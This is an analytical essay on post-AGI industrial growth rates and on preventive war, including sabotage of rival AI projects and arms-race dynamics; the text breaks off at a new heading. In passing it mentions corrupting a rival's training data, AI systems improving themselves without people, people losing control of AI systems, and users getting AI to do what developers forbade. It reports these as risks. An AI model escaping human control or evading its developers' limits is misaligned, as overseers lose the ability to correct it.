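Forethought estimates the initial doubling time of the robot factories in two ways. One is to calculate how long American factories take to produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves. Citing the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the note gives manufacturing $5.4bn of physical capital and $2.6bn of output in 2022, but both figures must be in trillions. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the same agency's accounts to put private capital in all industries at about $27 trillion, 5,000 times the printed figure for manufacturing. The error does not affect the ratio of capital to output, which is about two years.

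The simple ratio ignores the cost of labour, which makes the estimated time too short, but it also ignores that factories without people could run day and night, which makes the estimate too long. Forethought thinks the second effect is larger. It also assumes that AI management might make the same machines two to four times as productive, which brings its estimate to a year or less. Most of the reduction comes from this assumption, and without it the estimate stays closer to two years.

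The other way to make the estimate is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But robots are priced today on the assumption that the factory building them can spread its own cost over many years. If the number of robots doubles every year, the number of factories must too, and each factory has about one year to recover its cost. Building quickly also costs more. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI design and management bring it back down to about one year.

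Forethought puts less weight on this calculation than on the first, and their shared appendix concludes more loosely that early doublings would take a few years. Both calculations give one year partly because of how large Forethought judged each correction to be.

A constant doubling time gives ordinary exponential growth. Growth accelerates if manufacturers learn as they produce, making each generation of robots cheaper to build. Forethought expects, based on the cost histories of other industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the doubling time halves. Suppose it takes three doublings, starting at one year each. The first three take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. If this pattern continued forever, output would become infinite after six years, so physical limits must stop it earlier. Forethought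 guesses that doubling times could fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

### Binder's input-output calculation

Both of these routes reduce an economy to a single ratio. Binder's series instead uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. As Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, recounts, the projection was right to within a couple of percentage points, and military planners then took up the method to study how fast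 industry could mobilise for war. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.)

One can use such tables to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The calculation is easiest to follow in an economy with two industries.

Suppose the economy makes only steel and machines. A machine in the steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel a year, and each new machine contains 10 tonnes, so its steel takes half a machine-year. A machine in the workshop then takes nine months to build it, which brings the total to 1.25 machine-years. An economy with 100 machines can therefore build new ones at a rate of 80 a year if it puts 40 in the steelworks and 60 in the workshop. If 10% of the machines wear out each year, the net gain is 70 a year, a growth rate of 0.7 a year.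 When new machines start work at once, growth compounds continuously, and the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate, or just under a year in this example.

The net gain depends on the proportion of machines in each place. With 50 in each, the steelworks would make more steel than the workshop could use, and the net gain would fall to 57. The von Neumann rate is the rate at the best proportions.

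For a real economy the same reasoning gives

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x lists the yearly output of every industry, A the materials each industry uses up, D the replacement of worn-out capital, K the capital each industry needs, and g the growth rate. Only one value of g allows every industry a positive output, and this is the von Neumann rate.

Binder solved the equation for 398 American industries, using production methods from 2017. Binder assumed that robots costing $30,000 each and rented computing replace all the workers, and that plants run around the clock, as they might in wartime, with stops for maintenance. The resulting growth rate is 0.788 a year, a doubling time of about ten and a half months. Most of the factors the calculation omits would slow growth.

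| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants running around the clock | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 10½ months |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Also construction and delivery times | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Also consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

Long construction times reduce growth more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one. At the central rate, materials that spend two years in an unfinished factory could have multiplied nearly fivefold if working factories had used them. The 14-month figure in the table allows for an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Raising only the wait for buildings to two years lowers the central rate from 0.79 to 0.49. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two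 years.

Consumption slows growth because goods that people use up do not make more goods. An economy that reinvested half its output would double about every 20 months. The 26-month figure in the last row combines all the other delays with a standard economic model of how savers weigh the present against the future. Binder acknowledges that such a model may be a poor guide, since a government in an arms race could force the savings rate well above what its citizens would choose.

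Oil is the resource most likely to run short. The world has extracted about half of its recoverable oil, and around 1,500 billion barrels remain. Binder estimates that building a second copy of today's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, so oil could not support fivefold growth. A grid of solar panels with four hours of battery storage would lower the central growth rate to 0.45, a doubling time of about a year and a half. This is optimistic because four hours of storage does not last a night. Nuclear power would give a rate of 0.50. Metals are less of a constraint, because iron is abundant and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

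The result also depends on cheap robots. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the central rate falls to 0.46, and the doubling time is again a year and a half. Binder plays this down in an article for general readers, saying a tenfold increase would have no significant effect. The calculation is less sensitive to the choice of country. With free labour, present working hours and coarser data, the rate is 0.39 for Germany, 0.54 for the United States and 0.68 for France. Binder found no reliable data for China, so the two largest powers cannot be compared on this measure.

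In other respects the assumptions are too conservative, because companies designed their 2017 production methods around human workers and wages. A factory without people needs no offices. Machinery that lasts thirty years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, so engineers could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Binder also found that the von Neumann rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because firms have spent decades replacing workers with expensive equipment. If robots make labour cheap again, a steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery may be a better model than one with five workers and a lot of machinery.

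Combining these changes, Binder estimates a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The case for leaving out offices is strong, but the other changes are more speculative, particularly combining 1947 methods with modern robots. Binder is more careful than Forethought about the gains from better management, though. Binder credits AI with closing only about a third of the gap between the best plants and the average, because prices, location and errors in the data explain the rest.

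### Starting from today's economy

A maximum growth rate describes an economy that already has the right factories, and the present economy is far from having them. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, and by May 2025, according to Forethought, manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. In August 2026, Binder described AI-controlled robots that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and language models that can operate robot arms and fly drones.

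Some individual plants need very few people. In the most advanced chip factories, machines carry out nearly every production step, but technicians still maintain and repair the equipment. An engineer who had worked with robotic machining cells told Feynman that the cells often ran unattended for six hours or more, but that the company still needed people after more than a decade of trying to automate production fully. These plants also all depend on suppliers that employ people.

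The economy's current mix of output is also wrong for rapid growth. Machinery is about 1 percent of American output, but would be about 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Primary metals would rise from 0.6 percent to nearly 7 percent, and construction from about 5 percent to nearly 20 percent. The machine-tool plants needed for this shift would have to be built before they could produce anything.

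Binder modelled this conversion while holding consumption at its present level. Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because so little is produced today. Electricity output would take about four years to double and two more to double again, because power stations need a lot of capital and the industry is already large. By then the economy would have nearly the right proportions, and there would be tens of millions of robots. These estimates assume that AI able to do the work already exists and that investors move quickly.

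### Reasons to expect slower growth

The most specific worry is about chip production. In *Why AGI May not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States considers the effect of capable humanoid robots and AI that can do all office work at ten times human speed. The engineer estimates that, over two to three years, these would raise annual growth in advanced chip capacity from 14 percent to about 17 or 18 percent. At 18 percent, capacity would double in just over four years.

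The estimate is partly a guess, as the engineer says, but it rests on specific constraints. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it depends on specialised suppliers that are slow to expand. A batch of silicon wafers can take months to pass through a factory. Thousands of steps interact in ways that no simulation captures, so engineers have to run many batches to find the causes of defects. Robots would help little because the production line is already automatic.

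Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* agrees that chip production probably has the longest delay of any part of the process. Binder replies that data centres would be only about half a percent of output in the fastest-growing economy, and that expanding the chip industry further in advance can make up for long delivery times. But an input that makes up a small share of output can still hold up production, because a car is as useless without its chips as without its steel. The second reply is better, but it applies once the economy has had time to adjust, whereas the engineer was writing about the first two or three years. Both may be right, in which case chips would delay the explosion without much affecting its eventual speed. The importance of chips also depends on how many a robot workforce needs. Binder assumes that one server can replace more than a hundred workers, based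 on an estimate of the brain's computing power whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

Some economists think that tasks resisting automation would hold back everything else, because better machines help only so much when people still have to do the rest of the work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. Their preliminary estimate is that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, American private business would have missed out on 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity (output beyond what extra labour and capital explain) by 2023.

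Binder answers that people freed from the other tasks can do the ones that remain. If one task in twenty still needs a human, production can grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it runs out of workers, and Binder expects engineers to automate the last tasks in the meantime. This arithmetic assumes that workers are interchangeable, which is less true if the remaining task takes years to learn, such as repairing a lithography machine. Even so, a country could alarm its neighbours well before it reached complete automation, because a twentyfold increase in industrial capacity would be far larger than any military build-up in history.

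Binder acknowledges that regulation would also certainly slow deployment. Governments might refuse planning permission, protect jobs or ban some kinds of robot. But Binder thinks they would find it hard to stop an industrial explosion altogether, because the factories could go to any country that allowed them, and countries that forbade them would fall behind. This argument probably holds for permanent bans by single countries, but it applies less to delays of a few years, or to an agreement among the handful of states that could make the chips and robots.

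Most economists still forecast that AI will add at most a few percentage points to growth. One widely cited analysis, by a Nobel laureate, put the gain at about 1 percent of American GDP over a decade, but Binder objects that it more or less froze AI at its 2023 abilities. The low forecasts differ from Binder's estimate mostly because they assume that machines won't do all the work. If machines did, physical output would more than double every year at Binder's central rate. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, even if people still did the research. So mainstream theory does not rule out Binder's result if machines do all the work.

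Growth claims are also hard to compare because they use different measures. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as a rise of at least 30 percent in world output in a year, measured by official statistics. Binder counts machines, steel and electricity, and expects goods to become so cheap that GDP no longer tracks them well. The number of factories, which matters more than GDP in a war, could double every year while GDP grew much more slowly.

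*Explosive growth from AI automation* also warns against high confidence in any such prediction, because these predictions extend economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. The same is true of Binder's model. Leontief's success with steel covered five years of fairly normal growth, and no economy has ever come close to the proportions the model requires. In a repost of Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo comments that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is, which seems fair. If full automation arrives, one year is a reasonable estimate of the doubling time, with perhaps four months and four years as the outer limits for the first decade or so.

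### Warning time and the pressure to start

The head-start formula, 2^(L/T), gave a ratio of 16 to 1 for an hour's lead with assemblers. With ordinary industry, an hour's lead makes no meaningful difference, and the relevant leads are months or years.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a month's lead | Advantage from a year's lead | Lead needed for 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes (assemblers) | Growth reaches its limits first | Growth reaches its limits first | 30 minutes |
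| 5 weeks (machine shop in a shed) | 1.8 to 1 | 1,400 to 1 | 10 weeks |
| 6 months (redesigned industry) | 1.12 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 1 year |
| 1 year (2017 methods) | 1.06 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 years |
| 26 months (with consumption and delays) | 1.03 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 4 years 4 months |

If capacity doubles once a year, a government can discover its rival's build-up a month late and lose very little. Even if both sides turned all their capacity into equally good weapons and fought a battle that followed Lanchester's square law, which strongly favours the larger force, the side with the month's head start would win with only a third of its force left. The prospect of such losses would deter it from starting a war. With assemblers, a month would be long enough to lose everything, and a commander might have to decide within minutes whether an unusual energy reading meant a build-up.

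A slow build-up is also much harder to hide. Factories, mines and power stations are large, take months to build, and show up in satellite photographs and electricity use. Converting today's economy gives the most warning, because output rises slowly at first. On Binder's timetable, a country with a two-year head start would have quadrupled its electricity after six years, while its rival, four years into its own programme, would have doubled its own. The leader's advantage would then be only about two to one, and would reach the full four to one later.

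Whether this is enough warning depends on how fast governments act. Two years is a short time to pass a law, build a power station or negotiate a treaty, and, as Binder points out, a two-year lead means four times the production. So there is still pressure to go first with ordinary industry, as there is with assemblers, but it affects different decisions. Ministers would feel it when deciding whether to subsidise robot plants, lift environmental rules or skip a safety review. A commander in a crisis would feel it much less, because a yearly doubling time gives no reason to attack a day sooner. Such a race could be quite unstable as an arms race without making crises much more dangerous, although a government that can see itself falling behind for years also has years to consider a preventive attack.

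A head start is worth more if doubling times shorten. In the earlier example, where the doubling time halves after every three doublings, a country that starts a year ahead has an advantage of 2 to 1 after its third doubling, 4 to 1 after its sixth and about 11 to 1 after its ninth. This assumes that each country learns only from its own production. If the follower can buy or copy the leader's better machines, the gap grows more slowly, so the leader has a reason to keep its methods secret.

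Rapid growth would also affect when states arm. If capacity doubles every year, the steel used for a tank today could instead become machinery able to make two tanks next year, or four the year after. Building a weapon early would therefore mean giving up several later ones. In Richardson's equations, the coefficients for the burden of arms might rise during an industrial explosion before cheap production lowered them. A government that did not expect war soon would do best to build factories first and weapons later, so its capacity to make weapons would grow much faster than its army. Its rivals would see few tanks and many machine-tool plants, and would have to guess what the plants would make.

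## Attacking a rival before it pulls ahead

A country that expects to fall behind could try to make a deal with the country that is pulling ahead. War kills people and wrecks factories, so there is almost always some division of territory, trade and influence that both governments should prefer to fighting. If one has an 80 percent chance of winning, both do better by splitting what they are disputing about 80 to 20 than by fighting for all of it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why wars happen anyway. Governments keep secrets about their strength and determination, and have good reason to lie about them. They also can't always bind themselves to keep a bargain, and this second problem can make preventive war rational.

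A rising country might promise to keep sharing everything as it does now, but no court or police force can hold it to this. Once strong, it will be able to get more by threatening war, and its declining rival can foresee this. The rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a fair chance. As Fearon stresses, it attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. This can happen even when both governments agree completely about who is stronger and neither is unusually aggressive.

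### From equality to four to one

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turns this argument into a simple condition. Two countries share benefits worth 1 a year. The rising country's chance of winning a war is p now and p + D later. War permanently destroys a fraction d of the benefits, and the winner takes the rest. If the declining country fights now, it can expect a yearly benefit of

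(1 − p)(1 − d)

If it waits, the rising country could later get (p + D)(1 − d) by fighting and won't accept less. The most the declining country can keep is then

1 − (p + D)(1 − d)

If governments are patient enough to ignore what happens in the meantime, fighting now is better when the first expression is larger than the second, which simplifies to

D(1 − d) > d

Suppose two countries are equally strong until one begins doubling its strength every year, two years before the other can, which makes it four times as strong. If the chance of winning a war is proportional to strength, the leader's chance rises from 50 to 80 percent, so D is 0.3. Suppose also that war destroys a tenth of the benefits. The follower can expect 45 percent of the original total by fighting now. If it waits, the leader will insist on the 72 percent it could then expect from war, leaving the follower 28 percent, so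 the follower attacks. Both countries would have been better off with a permanent equal split. If war destroyed 30 percent of the benefits, the follower would get 35 percent by fighting and 44 percent by waiting, so it would keep the peace. Fighting and waiting are equally good for the follower when war destroys about 23 percent.

The two years of waiting also have some value. A leader that wants to avoid an attack could give up everything in dispute until it is strong. If it does, and governments value a benefit next year at 95 percent of the same benefit today, the break-even point falls to 18 percent. The first row of the table shows that case, and each later row changes one assumption.

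| What the calculation assumes | Most that war can destroy before attacking stops paying |
|---|---|
| A four-to-one advantage gives an 80% chance of winning | 18% |
| Strength counts as its square, which gives a 94% chance | 26% |
| There is an even chance that the rival never pulls ahead | 8% |
| A later war would cost the rival nothing | 44% |
| The rival takes all that both sides save by avoiding a later war | 70% |

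The last row reflects a difference between the two papers. Powell lets the declining country make the offers, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting later. In Fearon's model the rising country makes the demands and takes the savings. Fearon's condition for a preventive attack is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising country's chances before and after the shift, c is what war costs the declining country, and δ, a little below 1, is the present value of a benefit one period away. For patient governments (1 − δ)² is tiny, so the cost of war hardly restrains them. A country that expects its rival to pocket the savings from peace has little reason to preserve it.

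Which version fits depends on how hard each government can bargain, which no one can know in advance. But a large nuclear war would probably destroy more than any figure in the table, so two nuclear powers would have no reason to start one deliberately, even in the case shown in the last row. A limited attack is more tempting than a large war if the attacker believes it will stay limited.

### Doubt, secrecy and the first move

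If the rival's programme has an even chance of disappointing, the break-even point falls from 18 percent to 8, so doubt is a good reason to wait. But in the example, the follower's chance of winning falls to one in three after the first year, so a government that waits until it is sure of the danger may be too weak to do much about it.

Doubt about present strength, by contrast, can make both sides expect to win. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chance of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own army's reforms, but, as Fearon explains, it couldn't prove this to the Russians without giving away its plans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect similar trouble with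 AI. No one can count AI systems like planes or missiles, and tests of what AI systems can do are often wrong.

More information can make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain moved towards war in 1939 as it became surer that no concession it could accept would satisfy Hitler. Openness about AI projects would calm a government that had overestimated the danger, but it could alarm one that had underestimated it.

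Powell shows that much the same arithmetic applies to striking first in a crisis. Waiting gives the enemy the chance to strike first, which shifts power just as a year of faster growth does. If the attacker wins 60 percent of the time and the defender 40 percent, the gap of 0.2 replaces D, and the break-even point is about 17 percent. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself, since the governments of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. The advantage leaves fewer bargains that both sides can accept, which makes other disputes more dangerous.

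### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

A government might stop a rival's rise with an action much smaller than a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose that states deter one another by threatening to disable one another's AI projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the ability of nuclear powers to destroy each other even after being attacked. They think the threat already exists, because no great power would stand by while another gained complete control over it or lost control of an AI system that endangered everyone.

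*Superintelligence Strategy* most wants to deter an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without people. A developer with an AI researcher that worked at 100 times human speed could run 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. A rival a few months behind might then never catch up.

Sabotage would begin with spying on developers. An insider could then corrupt training data, or hackers could make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the developer might not notice the interference. If that failed, the attacker could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then hit the building with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments discuss these steps beforehand, so that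 none of them mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a general war. It also recommends building data centres above ground and far from cities. Burying them would take three to five times as long and would make other states suspect a bid for domination. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 for a similar reason.

States can only deter rivals this way if they can see what those rivals are doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that a red line must be something a rival can monitor, such as training a model with a certain level of hacking ability. Security also has to keep the model away from criminals and terrorists while still allowing foreign governments to watch the project and sabotage it. That balance looks hard to maintain, because a company that improves its security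 against thieves will also shut out some spies. Inspections could replace some of the spying if the developers allowed them.

Several critics doubt that governments would recognise the moment to act. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, while AI progress has no comparable threshold. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold warns that states might see too little of each other's work and be surprised by a sudden advance. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), treats as a key assumption that outsiders can monitor and stop progress at some level short of superhuman AI. Abecassis thinks a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI, could take only days or weeks, so a rival that waited for one to begin would act too late.

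Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if it turned out to be faster. They also argue that a red line can be vague. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and no one has taken down the American power grid. This example supports their argument less than it seems to, because everyone would notice a national power cut, while AI systems could be designing their successors inside a data centre that looks the same as usual.

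Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND raise a more basic difficulty. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its programme, and it would lose roughly the same if it ignored the threat and its rivals carried it out. It might as well continue. If success would be worth twenty times what the project costs, sabotage would have to work more than 95 percent of the time before the project stopped being worthwhile. Repeated sabotage might reach that level, since a project that faces five separate attacks, with a 50 percent chance of surviving each, has only a 3 percent chance of finishing.

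Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state determined to race. It makes that state spend money on protection and steers it towards safer methods, and a refusal to negotiate would reveal the state's intentions. These advantages are real, but they justify sabotage more as a way to slow a rival down than as a way to deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the criticism that a victim may not know whom to blame. MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, they write, and resembles American action against Iran's nuclear programme more than nuclear deterrence. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China could each hit back hard. Sabotage gains less than war because the victim can rebuild. But in Powell's terms it also destroys little, so a government will find it worthwhile to prevent a much smaller shift in power than would justify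 a war. This makes covert sabotage the most likely form of preventive attack, and the main danger is that the victim responds with something worse. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it gave up hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

Powell's condition assumes that a war fought later would be as destructive as one fought now. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could win later with almost no destruction. If the rival were certain to win and the war caused no destruction, the break-even point in the example would rise from 18 to 80 percent, and a desperate government might take almost any risk to prevent the rival's victory. But if the declining country keeps nuclear forces that can survive an attack, a later war would still ruin its rival, which limits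 how much the rival can demand. The incentive to attack early therefore depends heavily on whether AI could disarm a nuclear power.

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats an AI advantage that overcomes nuclear deterrence as possible, alongside lesser advantages, such as crippling cyberweapons, that would leave deterrence intact. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" and that a lead of mere months could be enough.

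The opposing argument is that an attacker would have to meet many demanding technical conditions at once to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a bearable level. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Winter-Levy and Lalwani, and Jim Mitre and colleagues at RAND, for this view. As a rough illustration, suppose a country has 800 warheads on ten submarines at sea and 100 on mobile launchers. An attack that destroys 95 percent of them leaves 45 warheads. If missile defences stop 90 percent of those, four or five still reach their targets. With 99 percent success at both stages, the average falls to 0.09. These averages make the attack look safer than it is, because each submarine carries 80 warheads and a flaw in the tracking system that hides one submarine may hide all ten.

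Tracking submarines may be the hardest part. Radar and light don't travel far through seawater, so even better software would need vast numbers of sensors. Automated factories might supply them, as Gubrud expected assemblers to do. The other side could respond with quieter submarines, decoys and attacks on the sensors. On land, AI could search satellite pictures for mobile launchers much faster than people can. But a weapon still has to arrive before the launcher moves, and tunnels and dummy launchers are cheap to build.

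Missile defence has a poor record. Despite heavy spending, the American Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s never came close to being able to stop a full-scale attack. Automated production would make interceptors cheaper, but it would also make missiles and decoys cheaper. An attacker might instead target the people who give the orders, by disrupting their communications or feeding them false information, an idea that *Superintelligence Strategy* calls a "fog of war machine". The weapons would remain intact, so a government that feared such an attack could allow submarine commanders to fire if they lost contact, or automate part of the decision, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system. These measures would make both retaliation and accidental launches harder to prevent.

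Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, in a 2025 essay for RAND, argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and compare people who speculate about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confident predictions about machines far beyond present ones, but it applies equally to Aschenbrenner's prediction that the attacker would win. With any technology that engineers can now describe, the defender has the easier task, because one surviving submarine is enough to retaliate and the attacker can't rehearse against the real force.

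A secure nuclear arsenal would reduce the reason for preventive action but not remove it. Nuclear threats aren't very credible against a rival that gradually takes over markets or wins small conflicts with better drones. A government that wrongly believes its missiles are vulnerable may also be quick to fire them in a crisis.

### How likely a preventive attack is

Estimates of how likely such an attack is differ enormously. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end among the writers they cite, and a 2025 RAND analysis by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Rendall and colleagues draw on RAND work by Burdette and Hiwot Demelash to give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks may not end a rival's programme. And since the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons,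 it is hard to imagine either starting a war over work that looks harmless.

The first of these reasons is getting weaker, given President Trump's declaration, also quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think an attack would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI systems were improving themselves explosively. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again to avoid being dominated. A conflict could also start over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

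History gives the low estimate some support. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments take preventive attack seriously, noting that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States attacked neither country. The preventive strikes that did take place, on Iraq in 1981 and on Iran in 2025, hit countries without nuclear weapons. The sample is small, and none of those programmes seemed likely to make nuclear deterrence obsolete. Even so, these cases suggest that one nuclear power is unlikely to attack another's data centres openly unless the danger looks immediate and overwhelming.

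### Making restraint believable

If the problem is that a rising country can't bind itself, one remedy is to find ways for it to do so. Fearon noted that a rising country might avert an attack by transferring some source of its military power to its rival. Patell and Guest examine how the United States, if it were about to gain a decisive advantage, could convince others that it wouldn't use that advantage to threaten their survival.

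Strategists have long studied costly signals, actions a government takes to show its intentions, chosen because they would be expensive to fake. Patell and Guest find that the timing of the cost matters a great deal. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating its rivals. It would gladly spend 10 now to look peaceful and avoid being attacked while it builds up, because it could still collect the 100 later. Its rivals therefore can't infer its plans from the spending. For the same reason, a later cost doesn't help if the government will bear it whatever it does. A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its word can work, but it must be at least 100. Even an aggressive government then keeps its promise, so its rivals don't need to know what kind of government they are facing.

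Patell and Guest describe two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Foreign governments may no longer be able to punish that country, and its own voters may not want to. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change, since a new president may not share their predecessor's scruples and a sitting president may lose theirs when domination becomes easy.

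Housing many American AI chips in a foreign country could create a large penalty for aggression. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. This deposit of chips would have to be enormous, and a country able to overpower its rivals might be able to take it back by force.

Patell and Guest also consider measures that remove the option of attack, which they call foreclosure guarantees. Developers could build AI systems that can't design superweapons, or that refuse to. But users often get AI systems to do what their developers have forbidden, an AI built for ordinary research might invent something dangerous, and a safe system might help to build an unsafe successor. Rivals would also need to know that no secret system existed. Another measure is the active shield, which Drexler proposed in 1987, a weapon that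 can fire only in response to aggression. Its owner would have a strong motive to trick it into detecting an attack, and the enemy to trick it into missing one. A lock that stops a missile from working inside a particular country's borders would be easier to trust, because the missile would only have to determine its location.

More ordinary steps could begin now, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Even these need careful drafting. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no service members and end within a week.

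None of this would reassure a government that was certain it would be dominated, but Patell and Guest argue, reasonably, that few governments would be certain. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one. If the rival gives each of the three an even chance, it puts the overall danger at one in eight. In the earlier model, assuming the rising country would win with certainty and without losses if the danger is real, this lowers the break-even point from 80 percent to less than 1 percent. Weak measures could therefore be enough if they come early, while these doubts remain.

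Other countries are less willing to accept measures that also preserve one country's lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. On one account, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to make American superiority permanent.

### The case against racing

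Some of the danger would disappear if the leading countries stopped trying to be first. Those who favour a race usually assume that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out that reasoning with the payoffs in the middle column below, then argue that it leaves out the catastrophes that racing makes more likely. The last column shows how the payoffs could change if we include those catastrophes, subtracting an illustrative 1.5 from each country's payoff if one country races and 3 if both do.

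| What the countries do | Payoff to one country, risks ignored | Payoff with shared risks |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 2.5 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | −1.5 |

In the middle column, a country does better by racing whether or not its rival races. In the last column, with these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below one half. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country's own racing makes its rival more likely to race.

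The same column also shows how a race could continue even after both countries expected to lose by it. Both end up at −1, but neither wants to stop alone and get −1.5. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this situation the "suicide region" and concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. With the numbers above, a pause could last if each side trusted the other to keep it. But where a country still does best by racing alone, as in the middle column, a pause would need enforcement.

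Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, name three dangers for an American government that tries to win the race to superintelligence: China might overtake it, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of the AI systems. The third danger sets this race apart from the nuclear arms race, because the winner could be neither country. They recommend that the United States work on AI safety, both alone and with others, and avoid provoking a contest. They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race. If they are right, American officials who announce that the race has begun give China a reason to join it.

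## Drone production in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Ukraine built a few thousand drones in 2022 and will probably build about eight million in 2026. Russia has expanded its production almost as fast. Consumer electronics and software make these drones cheap and give them most of their abilities. The war provides actual production figures to compare with the forecasts of Gubrud and Binder.

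Most of the drones are small quadcopters. Soldiers call them first-person-view (FPV) drones because the pilot wears goggles that show video from the drone's camera while steering it into the target. Both countries also build long-range attack drones, which are small aeroplanes that carry a warhead for hundreds of kilometres and crash into a building or power station. Russia's main type is the Geran, its version of the Iranian Shahed-136.

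### How fast output grew

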